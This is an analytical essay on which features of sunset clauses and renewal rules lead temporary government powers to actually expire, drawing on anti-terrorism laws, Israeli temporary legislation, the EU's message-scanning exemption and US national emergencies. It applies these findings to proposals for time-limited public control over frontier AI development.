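# What makes temporary powers end: features of time-limited powers that predict real expiry, and their use in controlling AI

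## Time-limited powers and the idea of temporary AI control

Governments often take exceptional powers for a limited time during a war or an epidemic, or after a terrorist attack. They usually do this with a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some researchers now propose temporary powers over the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), strong enough to stop a company from building a system at all. Governments have often kept powers they first took temporarily, so the history of such powers is directly relevant to whether a temporary regime for AI would end.

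### How a time-limited power finishes

Sunset clauses are old and common. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, reports that an overwhelming share of the laws the US Congress passes limit their own duration. The US Constitution also limits each grant of army funding to two years. Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would make legislators reconsider whether the country needed an army and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that each vote would give the opposition an occasion to alert the public.

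Gersen argues that a temporary law can be identical to a permanent one except in its default, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing. The default matters a good deal because passing any law takes time and bargaining.

When the date arrives, the legislature can renew the power for another limited term, make it permanent by removing the end date, or let it lapse. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Supporters later proposed making the ban permanent, but the proposal failed and the ban lapsed. The USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, also had temporary provisions. Congress extended them for three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006.

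A power lapses when its time limit runs out without renewal, and is repealed when a new law ends it. Practical expiry happens when officials stop doing what the power allowed, under that power or any other. For example, a parliament might let its health ministry collect phone-location records for one year during an epidemic. If the year runs out and parliament has not voted to extend the power, it lapses. If parliament passes a law in the eighth month to abolish the power, it is repealed. If the power lapses but the ministry goes on collecting the same records under an old customs statute, practical expiry has not happened.

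Repealing a power is usually harder than letting it lapse, because a lapse needs nobody's consent. During the first Congress's debate on import duties, Elbridge Gerry warned that if the act had no end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

### Why some people want temporary control of AI

The case for temporary control assumes that advanced AI will be most dangerous for a limited number of years, before people know how to build and govern it safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, calls this the acute risk period. MIRI (2017) described it as the time when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across cognitive tasks, might cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI wanted humanity to end that period first and make lasting choices about the future afterwards, in a calmer "stable period", because it expected irreversible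 choices made under time pressure to go very badly. In 2017 it hoped that a carefully limited AGI would help develop technology to end the danger. It changed its strategy in 2023, and the new objectives listed in MIRI (2024) include an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which depends much more on governments.

Temporary AI control would take a public authority, not just careful companies, because competition makes the dangers of AI worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four: people losing control of AI systems, malicious use, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian order. A developer that slows down to do safety work may hand the lead to a rival, and the same holds between countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,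 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, better algorithms let each chip do more, and developers release dangerous models that nobody can recall. It may be impossible to tell when this has happened, so Barnett recommends that governments act now, before the evidence is complete, to secure the option to restrain AI at fairly small cost.

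But restraint also delays whatever good advanced AI would do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says this is why most proposals to limit AI include an eventual end to the limits, and adds that the way they would end has received little attention. Nobody knows how long the acute risk period would last, or whether people would recognise when it was over. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, whereas the assault weapons ban ran for ten years.

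### Three forms of central control

A central AI regime gives one public authority control over the development of the most capable AI, or over permission to develop it.

The most drastic form is a single national project, in which a government takes direct control of its country's most advanced AI work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether the United States should do this, but describes how it might. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies. By claiming most of the necessary computing hardware, the government could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere without formally nationalising any company, though it is disputed whether the Act allows this. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project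 so that the United States would reach AGI first, while the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for public ownership because he does not trust oligarchs with what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Several allied countries could also run such a project jointly.

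An international limit on training would let AI companies keep operating but cap what they may build. Developers train a model by running arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Inspectors would track the chips. The proposed ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify such agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them name a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

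A cap on computing power also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes about 240 times as much computing today. Their agreement would therefore also restrict some AI research, extending a power that began with data centres to individual scientists.

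A licensing authority would intervene case by case. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how one could grow out of existing reporting rules. Companies would first notify the government of any very large training run, then submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually need approval before starting. Regulators could also require more tests or safeguards before a model's release, or block the release. Companies that refused to cooperate could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips. Licensing concentrates less power than a national project does because many competing developers could survive, but a single authority would still hold the power to refuse permission.

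### The promise to give the power back

People who study central control of AI take seriously both the possibility that it might prevent a catastrophe and the risk that whoever holds it might never give it up.

A project with a monopoly can wait. In its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, values a project run by several democracies largely because it could slow down at critical moments, when even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. Its models would also be easier to protect from theft.

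Forethought's earlier note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), offers a very uncertain best guess that centralising would do net harm. It accepts that one project would reduce racing among Western companies, but finds the effect on racing with China unclear, since China might speed up in response. Its main concern is power, since fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing once competitors were gone. A government could write checks and balances into the project, but these policies would be easier to reverse than the existence of a rival. The two notes are not strictly in conflict, because a coalition whose members can restrain one another differs from a project that answers to one government.

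Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse a system that tracks chips, training runs and researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without a halt a private company will probably build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every cognitive task), and perhaps one to ten people will control it. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that doing nothing keeps power dispersed, but it does not show that the regime would end. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lasting order as medium under a global halt, the same as under light regulation, and as high under a US national project. These ratings are only judgements, but the medium rating for a halt is more credible because Barnett and Scher favour one and have every reason to present it well.

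Temporary control of AI carries an unusual danger because the AI could help its controllers stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI that sifts vast amounts of data to identify dissenters, and commitments that bind indefinitely even if every party comes to regret them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes seriously an extreme case in which rapid progress leaves the first AGI project stronger than every government outside it. The project would then hand power back only if it chose to.

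Supporters of a temporary regime therefore need to make a credible promise to end it. Sincerity is not enough, because they need consent now, but the promise must be kept years later, perhaps under new leaders, by people who hold the power and know more than anyone else about whether the danger has passed. An end date is easy to write down, and Gersen raises the possibility that temporary laws are easier to pass than permanent ones and get less scrutiny at renewal. If so, an unenforced end date could do harm by winning consent for a power that people would have refused had they known it would stay.

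A promise that a power will be temporary can still help in bargaining. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the United States and its partners founded a satellite organisation in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the Americans 60.1 percent of the votes. In return for these quick and favourable terms, the United States committed to negotiating definitive agreements later. The other members could take that commitment more seriously because a satellite operator had no means of overpowering them. An AI licensing authority would be in a similar position, since it would normally depend on a legislature for money and on courts to enforce its orders, whereas a national project that had built superintelligence might depend on neither. An international limit on AI needs rival states to keep cooperating, which makes it easier to end, including too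 soon.

No central AI regime has yet run its course, so the evidence has to come from older temporary powers. Five features of powers that did lapse might make an end date more believable:

1. The power ends unless someone votes to continue it. Those who want to keep it must then assemble a majority, while its opponents only have to wait.
2. The power is narrow. Fewer officials and firms come to depend on a power that covers little, so fewer of them will fight for it.
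3. An independent reviewer, a person or body outside the agency that uses the power, reports on its use and on the need for it. Legislators then have facts that do not come from the agency asking for more time.
4. Government is divided, in the sense that parties or interests that disagree control the bodies whose consent renewal requires. Any one of those bodies can let the power lapse by withholding its consent.
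5. People can see that officials hardly use the power. It is difficult to argue that public safety depends on something that has sat idle.

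## How often temporary powers end, and what the record can prove

To test whether these five features help to end a power, a researcher would want a long list of temporary powers that records each one's features and what happened to it. Nobody seems to have compiled such a list. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), a study of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, reports that there is little empirical work on temporary laws of any kind. Most of the evidence comes from histories and close studies of a few anti-terrorism laws.

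### What counts as an ending

The health ministry's one-year power to collect phone-location records, the earlier example, could have five outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the phone-records power |
|---|---|
| Lapsed for good | The year runs out, the ministry stops collecting the records, and parliament never restores the power. |
| Lapsed and revived | The year runs out, but parliament restores the power some months later. |
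| Renewed | Parliament extends the power for another limited term. |
| Made permanent | Parliament removes the end date. |
| Ended only on paper | The year runs out, but the ministry goes on collecting the same records under an older statute. |

A power reaches practical expiry only when it lapses for good, so counting every lapse would overstate how often temporary powers end. Lauenroth (2025) reports in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that Section 702, a US foreign-surveillance power, lapsed in April 2024 and that Congress renewed it early the next morning. Technically, this revived a lapsed power, but a gap of a few hours changes very little. A legislature can also repeal a power before its end date, though Gersen thinks this is rare for short-term laws.

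The count also depends on when researchers make it. In 1978 Congress created the independent counsel, a prosecutor for cases involving senior officials, for five years. It renewed the law several times, including in 1994, before finally letting it lapse. A researcher counting in 1995 would have recorded the law as still in force.

### What researchers have found

Gersen gives examples of temporary laws that ended quickly and others that lasted a long time, but no overall rate of expiry. Every early American riot act except Connecticut's was temporary and expired after one to three years. For twenty years, Japan kept extending or re-enacting temporary laws to help its textile industry adjust.

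The Israeli study comes closest to a general count. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov) reports that most of the temporary laws in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws hardly ever do. Temporary laws also became more common, rising from 3.49 percent of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. By November 2020, they made up 50 of the 74 laws passed by the Knesset elected that year, according to *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020).

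This is good evidence that temporary laws can end, but many of them were nothing like emergency powers. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker stand in for the president during a trip abroad, and a more recent one let hunters reduce the crow population. Officials have little reason to keep powers like these. It can also be hard to tell when a law was supposed to end. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that lawmakers had used the wording of the end date to create ambiguity in 68 temporary laws.

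Anti-terrorism powers have a much worse record of ending. *Do sunset clauses work?* (Blackbourn, 2016) examined two Australian and three British anti-terrorism laws and concluded that their sunset clauses had "rarely led to the cessation" of the measures. Few Australian anti-terrorism laws have a sunset clause at all. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) found them in only two federal anti-terrorism laws, while *Review of Commonwealth Laws for Consistency with Traditional Rights, Freedoms and Privileges* (Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law, 2019) puts the number of counter-terrorism laws since September 2001 at 64. The two counts come from different years, so they give only a rough proportion.

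One of the Australian laws let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, obtain warrants to compel people to answer questions and to detain them for up to seven days. Parliament passed it in 2003 with a three-year limit. A parliamentary committee later advised that any renewal should last five years, but parliament chose ten. In 2014, before the next scheduled review, parliament extended the powers to September 2018. By then, ASIO had never sought to detain anyone (Blackbourn and McGarrity 2016, *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*).

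The early American record is similar. After September 11, Congress put end dates on three surveillance powers: roving wiretaps (which follow a suspect from phone to phone), access to business records, and surveillance of "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a foreign group. Lungren, who defends these powers, recounts that the 109th, 111th and 112th Congresses extended all three between 2005 and 2012. He credits their continued support to vigorous oversight and the requirement that a judge approve their use beforehand. If he is right, a safeguard can help a power survive by making it easier to defend.

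Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) studied COVID-19 laws as well as terrorism laws for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British organisation that supports parliaments abroad. Their report, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, concludes that sunset clauses are "often ineffective" at limiting emergency legislation, and that they work only with careful drafting and a substantive review. They chose their cases to find out what makes a sunset clause succeed or fail, so the report can't be used to estimate how often such laws expire.

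### Taxes and agencies

A single expiry rate for all temporary laws would mix powers that legislators hope to end with policies they intend to keep, including many tax provisions. Official cost estimates for a permanent US law cover only a fixed number of years (Kysar 2011, *Lasting Legislation*), so an end date within that period makes a tax cut look cheaper. The 2017 tax law was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, but the figure would have been $2.2 trillion without its end dates (Underhill and Ayres 2022, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*). Congress has periodically extended a package of tax provisions since the late 1970s. Those extensions show that a budget device worked as intended, and they are little evidence of whether governments give up emergency powers.

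The first US state law putting sunset clauses on state agencies passed in 1976, and half the states eventually adopted some version. Under these laws, an agency would close unless the legislature renewed it after a review. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, wrote in 1982 that "only trivial regulations" had gone, and guessed that legislatures would have repealed those anyway. The reviews required a lot of work from agencies and legislators, and enthusiasm soon faded.

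More recently, Ryan Quandt of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state-level reform, compared US states from 1963 to 2022. Earlier researchers had grouped together sunsets on agencies, sunsets on individual rules and resets led by a governor. Quandt separated them and estimated that agency sunsets raised output per person by roughly 27 to 60 percent over time, according to the institute's summary, *New Research*. That effect is far too large to take at face value for a system of agency reviews. Quandt also measured economic growth, not how many agencies closed.

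Sunset clauses seem to do better at clearing out old rules, which are easy to let go when nobody wants them any more. Australia makes nearly all its legislative instruments, the detailed rules that ministers and agencies issue under a statute, expire after ten years unless it exempts them or defers the date. Molloy and colleagues report that a review after the first decade found this system effective overall.

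A central AI regime could resemble a security power or a state agency, depending on its form. A national AI project would rely on secrecy and claims about national safety, much as surveillance powers do. A licensing authority would be more like a state regulator, with staff and regulated companies that had adapted to its existence. Neither comparison is encouraging about expiry, even though most of Israel's temporary laws expired.

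### Berman's argument

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman 2013) argues that sunset clauses in US counterterrorism laws have the opposite of their intended effect. Supporters expect Congress to pass a harsh law in a crisis and reconsider it calmly later. Berman gives two reasons why this calm reconsideration seldom happens.

One explanation is that supporters make wrong assumptions about how the world will have changed by the end date. The second vote can correct the first only if something important is different, such as the level of fear or what legislators know. Australia's 2014 extension fits this explanation well. The government justified it by citing the escalating terrorist situation in Iraq and Syria, so parliament voted under the pressure of a new threat eleven years after the original law.

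Berman's other explanation is the President's outsized role in counterterrorism policy. Congress votes on renewal, but much of the relevant information is secret and held by agencies that answer to the President. A legislator who doubts that a power is necessary may find it hard to contradict the people who use it.

Lauenroth agrees that the executive dominates national security, but argues that an end date is valuable because presidents guard their powers and will veto a repeal, whereas a veto cannot preserve a power that Congress declines to renew. An end date also forces officials to explain themselves to Congress. He and Berman disagree about whether the legal advantage of an end date outweighs the executive's control of information and its ability to invoke danger. The record up to 2013 supports Berman, though Congress came much closer to dropping Section 702 in 2023 and 2024, after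 revelations that FBI staff had misused it.

Berman adds that sunset clauses make it easier to pass excessive laws. If Congress then fails to correct those laws at renewal, the sunset clause will have helped to entrench them. There is some direct evidence that sunset clauses make laws easier to pass. In Australia, the opposition would support ASIO's new powers only with a sunset clause. Bar-Siman-Tov and his colleagues found Knesset members who said they would oppose a law if it were permanent but accept it if it were temporary.

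An experiment by Underhill and Ayres gave more mixed results. They asked 1,639 US adults to read a proposed law on drug overdoses or public health insurance. They randomly varied the law's end date (none, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation) and its political leaning (liberal, conservative or neither). End dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were not legislators and the laws did not concern security, so the results hardly refute Berman, but they suggest that an end date wins over only some opponents.

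Lauenroth objects that critics who blame sunset clauses for legislative overreach have found only a correlation. This is fair, because a frightened legislature might pass a harsh law with or without an end date. But his own case has the same weakness. He claims that a sunset clause would "almost certainly" have led to a narrower version of the 2001 authorisation to use military force. To support this, he contrasts two war authorisations that had no end date with Section 702, which had one, but wars and surveillance programmes differ in so many other ways that the contrast can't show the end date made the difference.

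### From a renewal rate to a lifetime

A power that is usually renewed may not last long if it comes up for renewal often enough. Suppose each renewal vote has the same chance p of failing, whatever happened at earlier votes. The power then has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of surviving n votes.

| Chance that each vote fails | Alive after 5 votes | After 10 votes | After 20 votes | After 30 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
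| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

If each annual renewal vote has a 10 percent chance of failing, only 35 percent of powers will still be in force after ten years. With a 5 percent chance, 60 percent will be. Ending powers this way could do harm as well as good. Scher and colleagues think a halt to advanced AI might have to last for decades. With a 5 percent chance of failure at each annual vote, such a halt would have a 79 percent chance of ending within thirty years, whether or not the danger had passed.

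Whether a temporary power lasts depends on how many renewal votes it faces, and longer terms mean fewer votes. ASIO's questioning and detention powers needed only two renewals to last from 2003 to 2018. If each vote carried a 10 percent chance of ending a power, it would survive two renewals 81 percent of the time. Annual votes over the same fifteen years would have required fourteen renewals, and the power would have survived them all about 23 percent of the time. Legislatures also tend to lengthen terms as a crisis continues. In 2020 the Knesset let criminal suspects attend hearings by phone or video for a few weeks, then extended the arrangement for a full year.

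The formula assumes that renewals are independent, which they plainly are not. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, and the Knesset has extended it every year since. If each extension had carried an independent 5 percent risk of failure, the emergency would have had only about a 3 percent chance of surviving seventy votes. At 10 percent, the chance would have been about 1 in 1,600. Israel is an extreme case, but it is hard to believe that each of those votes carried a real risk of failure.

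Part of the reason is that some powers are much less likely to end than others from the start. Suppose half of all temporary powers have a 20 percent chance of ending at every vote and the other half have no chance. The average chance at the first vote is 10 percent, so the simple formula predicts that 35 percent will survive ten votes. About 55 percent will actually survive, because every power in the second half does. Those powers then make up nine in ten of the survivors, so only about 2 percent of survivors will end at the eleventh vote. An observer might conclude that renewal had become a habit, although no individual power had become less likely to end.

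Renewal can also become a habit. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that Knesset members find it easier to approve a law that parliament has approved before. People who have come to rely on a law may also campaign to keep it. Other events can make renewal harder, as the FBI's misuse of Section 702 did.

Several votes may also reflect a single decision. The three US surveillance powers that Lungren describes came up for renewal together and were all extended. A researcher should treat three powers extended on three occasions as roughly three observations rather than nine. Even those three are related, since many of the same legislators vote from one Congress to the next.

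### What so few cases can prove

A few renewals are weak evidence that temporary powers do not end. Suppose that five security powers each come up for renewal once and all five survive. If each vote had a 45 percent chance of failing, this would still happen about one time in twenty, and with a 10 percent chance it would happen 59 percent of the time. Five cases can rule out the idea that sunset clauses nearly always work, but they cannot show whether a power will probably last for decades or be gone in seven years.

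The choice of cases also distorts the record. Scholars tend to write about controversial laws and overlook powers that lapse quietly, which may partly explain why Bar-Siman-Tov's broader study found so much more expiry than people expected. A search that starts from known lapses has the opposite problem, because it misses the powers that survived. If most powers that lapsed were narrow, that proves little until someone checks how many narrow powers survived. ASIO's detention power shows why such checks matter, since parliament renewed it even though nobody had ever used it.

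The five features also tend to occur together. When Australia's government first proposed ASIO's new powers in 2002, they would have applied to children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention through repeated two-day periods. Long debate and strong opposition produced a narrower law with an end date and a compulsory review. If such a law later lapsed, the cause might be any of these features, or the opposition that had insisted on all of them. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and there are far too few known lapses to cover them all.

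Legislatures also decide which powers get an end date. They may attach one to a power they already doubt, and its later lapse could then be due more to those doubts than to the clause. *Law and the Limits of Government*, a book on temporary and permanent laws, also argues that legislatures pass temporary laws partly to reduce public opposition. If so, sunset clauses could end up on the most objectionable powers, including ones that officials are determined to keep. Comparing temporary powers with permanent ones could therefore make sunset clauses look more or less effective than they are.

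Theory does not settle the matter either, because an end date could shorten or lengthen a policy's life. Supporters must win a second vote to keep the policy, but Gersen points out that opponents also have a reason to wait for the end date instead of fighting for repeal.

The details of a single case can sometimes show more than a count of cases. If legislators supported a power until they read a reviewer's finding that it was useless, and cited that finding when they refused to renew the power, the review probably mattered, even if there are few similar cases. Debates and voting records can provide such evidence, though legislators do not always give their real reasons.

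## What happens if nobody votes

Under default termination, a power ends if nobody acts, so the people who want to keep it must get it renewed. How hard this is depends on who must act, by what majority and by what date, so one power can be much harder to renew than another with the same end date.

### Who has to act

Suppose the law that lets a country's health ministry collect phone-location records ends on 30 June. To keep the power, the government has to introduce an extension, find time for a debate and win a vote before then. Any second chamber has to agree too. If any of these steps fails, even because of a crowded timetable, the ministry must stop collecting records on 1 July.

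The required majority matters most when many members stay away, because absences hurt whichever side needs an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members. If 80 of 200 members vote to keep a power, 60 vote to end it and 60 are absent, the power survives under a simple majority, which counts only the votes cast. If keeping it takes an absolute majority, the power ends, because 80 votes fall short of the 101 needed. If ending it takes an absolute majority, the power survives, because only 60 members voted to end it.

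| Renewal rule | What it takes to keep the power | If parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Default termination by ordinary law | Parliament passes an extension, which it can amend | The power ends |
| Order that parliament must approve | A minister drafts an order and parliament accepts it as it stands | The power ends |
| Renewal by the executive alone | A president or minister signs a notice | The power continues if someone signs |
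| Tacit renewal | Nothing | The power continues |

The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* describes British procedures of two of these kinds. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a minister's order. Under the negative procedure, the order becomes law after a set period unless either House objects, which amounts to tacit renewal. The EU's AI Act also renews some of the European Commission's powers tacitly.

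Several British anti-terrorism powers would have lapsed unless Parliament approved their renewal, but the renewal debates were brief or involved few members. In 2003, when the House of Lords debated renewing the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, only four members spoke, including the minister who had introduced the order. In 2006, thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the measures that replaced control orders.

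Poor attendance might only mean that most members were content with the powers, but some who attended said they could not judge them. In 2009, Baroness Neville-Jones complained of a "short and incomplete debate, uninformed about the current terrorist threat". An MP at the 32-minute debate had expected to hear how the measures had worked over the previous five years, but did not. Default termination forced Parliament to hold these votes but did not give it the information it needed to use them well.

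An order that parliament cannot amend also gives the government a bargaining advantage. The political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of take-it-or-leave-it vote in 1978. Suppose a power's breadth runs from 0 (no power) to 10, and the member in the middle of the range of opinion wants 4. If parliament could amend the order, it would settle on 4. If it can only accept or refuse, and refusing means 0, the middle member will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as close to 4 as 0 is. A government that wants as much power as possible will therefore ask for 8.

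More generally, if the middle member wants a breadth of *m* and refusal leaves a smaller breadth *d*, the government can get a breadth of up to 2*m* − *d*. If refusal left a breadth of 3 instead of none, the broadest renewal the government could get would fall from 8 to 5. An end date that removes the whole power at once can therefore weaken the legislators it was meant to help, because they dislike losing the power so much that they accept a bad renewal.

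### The EU's permission to scan messages

In 2026 the European Parliament voted on the same temporary power under two different defaults. The power was a permission for companies rather than a government, but it had an end date, like any power under a sunset clause.

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 it has covered web-based email and messaging services. Some of these services had been voluntarily scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse and for attempts to groom children. In July 2021, the EU gave them a temporary exemption so they could continue while it negotiated a permanent law. The exemption was due to end in August 2024, but the EU extended it to 3 April 2026. The permanent law was still not ready, so in December 2025 the Commission proposed another extension, to April 2028.

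Most members of the European Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension. On 11 March they voted 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, to extend the permission until August 2027, according to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Their amendments, in the Parliament's *Amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2026), would have limited scanning to users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a link to abuse material. The amendments would also have excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

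The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, backed the Commission's version without changes. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), talks between the two sides broke down on 16 March. Ten days later, the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The permission therefore expired after 3 April, as the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) had announced.

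On 2 July, the Council adopted a text to restore the permission until April 2028. In the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), Italy explained that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had invited the governments to seek agreement at second reading. At that stage, unlike at first reading, the Council's text becomes law if the Parliament takes no decision within three months, and only an absolute majority of members can reject or amend it. The Council had to vote to start this process, but for the Parliament the rule worked like tacit renewal.

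On 9 July, the Parliament voted on a motion to reject the text. The motion needed an absolute majority, which was 360 of the 719 members, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). It failed with 314 votes in favour, 276 against and 17 abstentions. Members then amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. A second motion, to reject the amended text, also failed, with 276 votes in favour, 286 against and 30 abstentions. The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July, and the permission returned on 31 July after a gap of almost four months. Most platforms seem to have kept scanning during the gap.

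The voting rule mattered more than any change of opinion. Members' votes against the permission barely changed, from 311 in March to 314 in July. Votes for it rose from 228 to 276 but were still fewer than those against when the first July motion failed. The table applies three voting rules to each vote.

| Rule | 26 March: 228 to keep, 311 to end | 9 July, first motion: 276 to keep, 314 to end | 9 July, second motion: 286 to keep, 276 to end |
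|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority decides | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| Keeping it takes an absolute majority | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Ending it takes an absolute majority | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The rule in the first row applied in March and the rule in the last row applied in July. The March vote would not have stopped the permission under the July rule, and a simple majority rule in July would have let the first motion reject the text before anyone could vote on encryption. Members might have behaved differently under another rule, and 112 of them did not vote on the first motion. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the permission. Its *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) complains that the largest political group used an urgent procedure to skip the committee stage and hold the vote at the last session before the summer break, when many members are away.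 The legal scholar Stephan Dreyer, in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026), also calls the procedure unusual, though formally within the treaty.

The rule also determined how broad the permission would be. An amendment to stop scanning for previously unknown abuse images got 345 votes to 237, and one to stop scanning for grooming got 346 to 254, but both failed because they needed 360. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) records that an amendment to the article containing the end date fell seven votes short, at 353 to 254. Most voting members seem to have wanted a narrow permission in both March and July, but they got none in April and a broad one in July.

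Some governments also accepted terms they disliked in order to close the gap. Italy restated its "strong opposition" to mass scanning of messages by private companies, but voted for the Council's text to keep enforcement going. France objected to the exclusion of encrypted messages but consented so that reports of abuse could resume. Romer and Rosenthal's argument predicts this behavior when the alternative to a bad renewal is no renewal.

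The new permission ends on 3 April 2028 unless the EU extends it again. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the Commission to report within 18 months on how the permission has worked. If the Commission takes the full 18 months, the report will arrive about nine weeks before the permission ends. The Commission proposed the last extension fifteen weeks before the end date, so it could easily propose the next one before the report is finished.

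### How the US president came to control the default

Before 1976, US national emergencies did not end automatically. Becky Little writes on the History channel's website that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass by simple majority and the president cannot veto.

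The Supreme Court removed that check in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about deportation. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the country after his student visa expired, but the House of Representatives overruled the decision by resolution. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Concurrent resolutions under the National Emergencies Act did not meet this requirement, so in 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which a president can veto.

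With every member voting, ending an emergency used to take 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate. It now takes 290 and 67 if the president vetoes the resolution, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 senators. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell well short of two-thirds.

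By law, an emergency still ends by default, but it continues as long as presidents sign one notice a year, and Congress can rarely stop them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists an emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, that the president renewed for the 46th time in November 2025. Another Iran emergency, from April 1980, remained in effect after the president had revoked the prohibitions it was declared to support. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number in force at 48, though counts differ slightly.

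Many of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress might well renew if it had to vote, so the total overstates how many continue against its wishes. Congress can also end an emergency when the president doesn't resist, as it did with the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. But the border case shows that a majority of both houses is no longer enough when the president does resist. Congress could change this, because most of the president's emergency powers come from statutes, not the Constitution (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). A bill introduced in 2019 would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, but a president would probably veto such a bill too.

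### Making each renewal harder

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter default in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

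This rule gradually shifts control of the emergency to the opposition. A government with a reliable 55 percent majority could keep renewing an ordinary temporary power, but it would lose this one after a few months unless it persuaded some of its opponents. If support stayed at 65 percent, the emergency would end at the vote that requires 70 percent. The 458 members of the European Parliament who backed a narrower scanning permission in March were 64 percent of the whole chamber, so even that popular measure would have failed that vote if the threshold were a share of all members.

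South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and later ones need 60 percent, or 240 of the Assembly's 400 seats. The threshold never rises above 60 percent, so a large enough majority can keep renewing the emergency indefinitely. The African National Congress alone held more than 240 seats until 2019.

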